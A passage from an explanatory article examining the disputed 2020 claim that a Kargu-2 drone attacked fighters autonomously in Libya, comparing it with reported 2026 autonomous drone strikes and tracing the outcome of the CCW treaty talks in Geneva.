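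Human Rights Watch chose its words more carefully, although its arms director, Mary Wareham, had been a founding coordinator of the Stop Killer Robots coalition. She wrote in an email to the New York Times that loitering munitions show how human control over life-and-death decisions "is eroding, potentially to an unacceptable point". Her point would hold even if an operator had approved every Kargu-2 strike in Libya. When Human Rights Watch (2021) called for treaty negotiations that December, it described autonomous weapons as something that "several countries are developting". Business Insider had quoted the organisation's call for a "preemptive ban" alongside the Libya story. A ban can only be pre-emptive if nobody has used the weapons yet, so the quotation was hard to reconcile with the headline above it.

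### How the claim lasted

Reference works record both hedged and unhedged versions of the claim. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, holds a copy of *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* and lists the case as Incident 121. The case title includes "Allegedly", but it also uses both "Autonomous" and "Remotely Used" for the drone, which repeats the ambiguity of the Panel's "remotely engaged".

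A widely read online encyclopedia gives conflicting accounts in its article on the Kargu. According to one passage, the drone used artificial intelligence to detect and attack its target "without command", in what "was considered" the first attack by drones acting on their own initiative. The supporting references include the New York Post story. A few sentences later, the article states that STM has never demonstrated such a capability and that a human operator selects the target in its promotional films.

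Academic writing has repeated the assumption that people died. A Utrecht University blog post rightly notes that the Panel's wording is unclear and quotes Franke and McDonald, but then asks whether "the Kargu-2 or the loitering munitions" was responsible for "the death of the combatants". The Panel reported no such deaths, and the Kargu-2 is itself a loitering munition.

More recent coverage suggests that the Libyan case is no longer securely established as the first of its kind. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist, which had started the story, published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, about a test in Ukraine two years earlier that a senior figure in the country's defence industry had described to the magazine. Hambling's 2021 headline had said that drones "may have attacked" humans, so the new headline does not strictly contradict it, but it does imply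 that the magazine knew of no confirmed autonomous killing in Libya.

Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) omits the Kargu-2. It describes the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, as the "first publicly reported use" of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. It would not be the first reported use, because newspapers around the world had reported one in 2021.

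## Why does the case keep returning in disputes over autonomous weapons?

The Panel made an alarming claim about the Kargu-2 but left out the facts that would confirm or refute it, so people on opposite sides of the debate about autonomous weapons can cite the same two sentences from its report. Campaigners for a treaty said in 2021 that such weapons had arrived and that no rules covered them. Sceptics such as Ulrike Franke and Jack McDonald replied that the Panel had shown much less than the press had claimed. Lawyers tend to assume for the sake of argument that the Panel was right and ask what the law would have required of the people who launched the drone.

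### The case for settling the definitions

The commentary that UNIDIR published in mid-2021 argues for action without assuming that the Kargu-2 was an autonomous weapon. It says the drones could probably pick out moving people and vehicles in video but could not set priorities or apply the laws of war. It places them in a "fuzzy gray zone" between automation and autonomy and says many more weapons will join them. States would struggle to write a definition broad enough to cover such weapons and still precise enough to be useful. Waiting would not make this easier, so the commentary urges states to find answers before the CCW's review conference that December. They would also have to work out how to certify that a weapon with autonomous features is accurate and predictable.

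Most of this holds even if an operator approved every strike in Libya. The weak point is the claim that the drone's use there is "proof that the technology will be used regardless of whether it's ready". Kargu-2s certainly reached Libya, but if operators chose the targets, the crews never relied on the software that was most likely to fail. The commentary also predicted that the first users would be those willing to try "highly imperfect weapons" rather than rich, cautious states. That prediction has held up better, because the main combat cases reported since then come from Ukraine and Russia, in the middle of a war.

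### The law, supposing the Panel was right

Hitoshi Nasu, writing for West Point's Lieber Institute, thought the debate about whether a robot had killed someone was "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. For him the important questions were whether the drone could comply with the law of armed conflict and whether the crew had used it lawfully.

Commanders and operators must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. Software trained to recognise uniforms might help, but fighters in a civil war often wear civilian clothes, and a farmer may carry a rifle to defend his land. Nasu proposes sending the drone only where nobody expects civilians, after taking every feasible precaution to make sure that none are there. A commander could then meet the legal duty before launch, even if the drone flew offline.

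The retreat raises a harder problem because fleeing soldiers are still lawful targets, but soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are not. Nasu doubts that image software could recognise someone who is unconscious or has internal injuries. It might detect a dropped rifle, but some soldiers who want to surrender can't let go of their weapons. He concludes that using a drone while knowing it cannot spare such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, which customary law forbids.

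Under this analysis, the limits set before launch matter a great deal, because a crew without a data link could not carry out the duty to call off an attack. Nasu also assumes more than the evidence supports. He describes the Kargu-2 as capable of selecting and engaging people, for which the main public evidence was STM's advertising. He also writes that the Panel noted its effective use in hunting down retreating troops, but the Panel wrote that the troops were attacked by combat drones "or" by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2.

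Nasu sees no gap in accountability, because commanders answer for every weapon they use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, disagrees, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably after losing contact is unlikely to face prosecution. They are partly addressing different questions, since a commander can breach a legal duty without a prosecutor being able to prove a crime. Neither view has been of much use in the Libyan case so far, because nobody has publicly identified a commander, an attack or a victim.

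The ICRC's online casebook, which includes the teaching case by Rešlová, carries a warning that the facts in some of its texts "may not always be proven", because the editors choose texts that raise interesting legal questions. Readers need the warning for this case because the summary says that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed in Libya" but, in the same sentence, treats it as certain that the weapon "targeted fleeing fighters". Students can learn as much law from a hypothetical attack as from a real one, so the Kargu-2's inclusion in the casebook is not evidence that the attack happened.

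### Why nobody has settled it

The case keeps returning partly because states have never agreed what an autonomous weapon is. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) cites the UN's disarmament office as saying that there is still no generally accepted definition. McDonald told The Verge that people differ on whether to call loitering munitions lethal autonomous weapons systems, and that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" has moved over the decades. The Verge pointed out that a landmine is a killer robot under a loose enough definition. Two people could therefore agree on everything that happened in Libya and still disagree about whether it involved an autonomous weapon.

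Péter Marton, who teaches international relations in Budapest, thinks that Franke and other sceptics define "autonomous" too strictly. In *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, he accuses them of confusing "autonomous" with "sentient" and compares the Kargu-2's decisions to those of a spam filter. His point about the word is fair, but it does not answer Franke's complaint that the Panel never said how independently the drone had acted.

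Marton also describes the drone's control unit, which has one button marked "strike" and another marked "abort". If the link fails after the operator presses "strike", he writes, the drone has to distinguish an armed soldier from "Uncle Joe with a hoe" without the operator's help. If so, an operator could approve a strike before the software classifies the target, and one side could call that strike human-controlled while the other called it autonomous. But a picture of the buttons does not show how the software behaves after the link fails, and Marton says he is speculating about how the crews programmed the drones in Libya.

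Another obstacle is that a weapon's capability does not show how a crew used it. McDonald and Kallenborn agreed on this, though they read the Panel's report differently. Kallenborn told The Verge that autonomy is a matter of programming, so a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode.

The explosion then destroys much of the evidence that might have answered the question. UNIDIR warned that even examining a weapon's insides will not always show what it can do. Gerald Mako adds in Small Wars Journal that a drone working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If the Panel was right about Libya, there may therefore be very little evidence of it, which also makes the claim almost impossible to disprove.

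### Later cases, compared by their evidence

Three cases reported in 2026 come with more detail than the Libyan one, but each leaves something important unproven.

| Case | Who says the drone chose its target | Supporting evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | The Panel, about a class of weapons | Sources that readers cannot check | Any specific strike |
| Ukraine, 2024 | A Ukrainian drone maker | Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards | Video of the attack, or confirmation from Kyiv |
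| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Ukrainian investigators | Wreckage, including a computer | An account from the Russian side |
| Sweden, January 2026 | Reports of a company's trial | A continuous data link and a pilot on standby | Combat conditions |

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center, gave the Ukrainian account at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in 2024 and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for and attacked targets. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

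This account is far more specific than paragraph 63, because a named person in the industry gave the number of drones, the place and the result of one operation. But nobody watched the attack. The deaths are an inference from what piloted drones later showed, and many other weapons were killing soldiers on that stretch of front. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones, and "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" sounds a lot like a sales pitch. On the other hand, the story is awkward for his country, which bans AI from the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal, and has supported UN resolutions on the human role in the use of force. InternetUA reports that a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems.

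The attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 has the strongest physical evidence. A small winged Russian drone heading for propane tanks at a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in their forties. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, summarises a New York Times investigation in which experts said that the AI, not a human commander, had made the final decision to strike. Ukrainian officials found an Nvidia minicomputer in the debris. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), they also examined wrecks from several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that forensic analysis showed the drone was flying with no link to an operator. Russia has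 not publicly acknowledged the incident.

Even so, the drone does not seem to have targeted the three people it killed. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks, and it crashed on the way. A human pilot might or might not have cleared the wall. The case shows that civilians can die when a drone carries out a narrow instruction badly, which is a different danger from a drone that selects people as targets. The same kind of examination might not settle the Libyan case either. A Kargu-2 carries a radio whether or not its crew uses it, so finding a radio in the wreckage would not show that an operator had approved the strike.

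The Swedish trial shows that a data link is weak evidence of human control over a strike. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) describes a small BAE Systems drone flying over a snowy test range with software from the company Scaleout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits and pressed the start button, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, notes that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The link worked throughout, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The drone was carrying out a preset search under supervision, on a range where the worst likely mistake was blowing up the wrong vehicle. BAE's press release about the trial did not mention the strike.

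### What the Ukrainian "first" means for Libya

When New Scientist reported the Ukrainian test in June 2026 as the first killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones, some readers remembered that Hambling had raised that possibility in the same magazine five years earlier. The new report contained no evidence about Libya, but this time someone from the country that launched the drones said openly that the drones had chosen their own targets. A reader commenting under the Tom's Hardware article recalled the Kargu-2 and suggested that this might be the first time the people who launched such a drone had admitted it.

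The two accounts are compatible because the Panel reported no deaths from a Kargu-2. Kyiv has not confirmed the deaths reported from the Ukrainian test. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, calls the test the "first confirmed death" caused by a fully autonomous weapon, relying only on Kokhanovskyy's account. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says only that it was "probably" the first time.

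Marton disputed the claim of a "first" and offered Libya as an earlier case. He also pointed out that Ukraine had reportedly used similar drones against vehicles in 2023, and that soldiers could have been inside. The same issue arises in Libya, because the Panel mentioned convoys as well as troops. A drone that searches only for trucks can still kill their drivers, so the date of the first killing depends partly on whether such deaths count. Marton's Hungarian translation of paragraph 63 also replaces the Panel's "or" with "and", which would lead his readers to think that autonomous weapons definitely took part in the attacks.

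The 2026 reports therefore leave the Libyan case unresolved but make it less useful as a milestone. They provide an example of an autonomous killing with a named source, so anyone who still cites Libya as the first has to explain why the Panel's unsupported sentence should count.

### The two-tier proposal and the talks in Geneva

The main proposal for new rules would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC set out a version of it at the CCW talks in August 2021, in the statement reprinted by Rešlová. That version would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and any designed or used to attack people directly. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons could operate, and the situations in which forces could use them. People would also have to supervise these weapons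 and be able to switch them off in time.

Under these rules, the legality of a Kargu-2 attack would depend on details that the Panel did not give. A drone set to search for soldiers would be banned. One set to search for Pantsir air-defence systems would have an acceptable target, because these are military by nature, while a truck may be military only because of who is using it. Either search would conflict with the supervision requirement if the drone flew without a link. But if an operator had picked out a particular truck and the drone only steered itself into it, the rules would not apply, because the drone would not have been acting as an autonomous weapon.

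States had a chance to start negotiating such rules at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, the year UN secretary-general António Guterres had set as the deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

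Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", the closest it came to the two tiers. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, although the second echoes the convention's full title, which begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report carried by ABC News also says that states will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement",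 while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The result fits Nasu's view in 2021 that a weapons treaty works only when states share a political interest in it. But he was arguing against a complete ban, while Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in Geneva.

Libya seems to have played little part in the argument by then. Neither the Associated Press report nor Løvold's account mentions it, though a delegate may have raised it in the talks that were held behind closed doors. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already been used "in some select instances", which might include Libya. A week before the conference ended, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argued for a treaty by citing the soldiers killed near Bakhmut and the civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia, and did not mention the Kargu-2.
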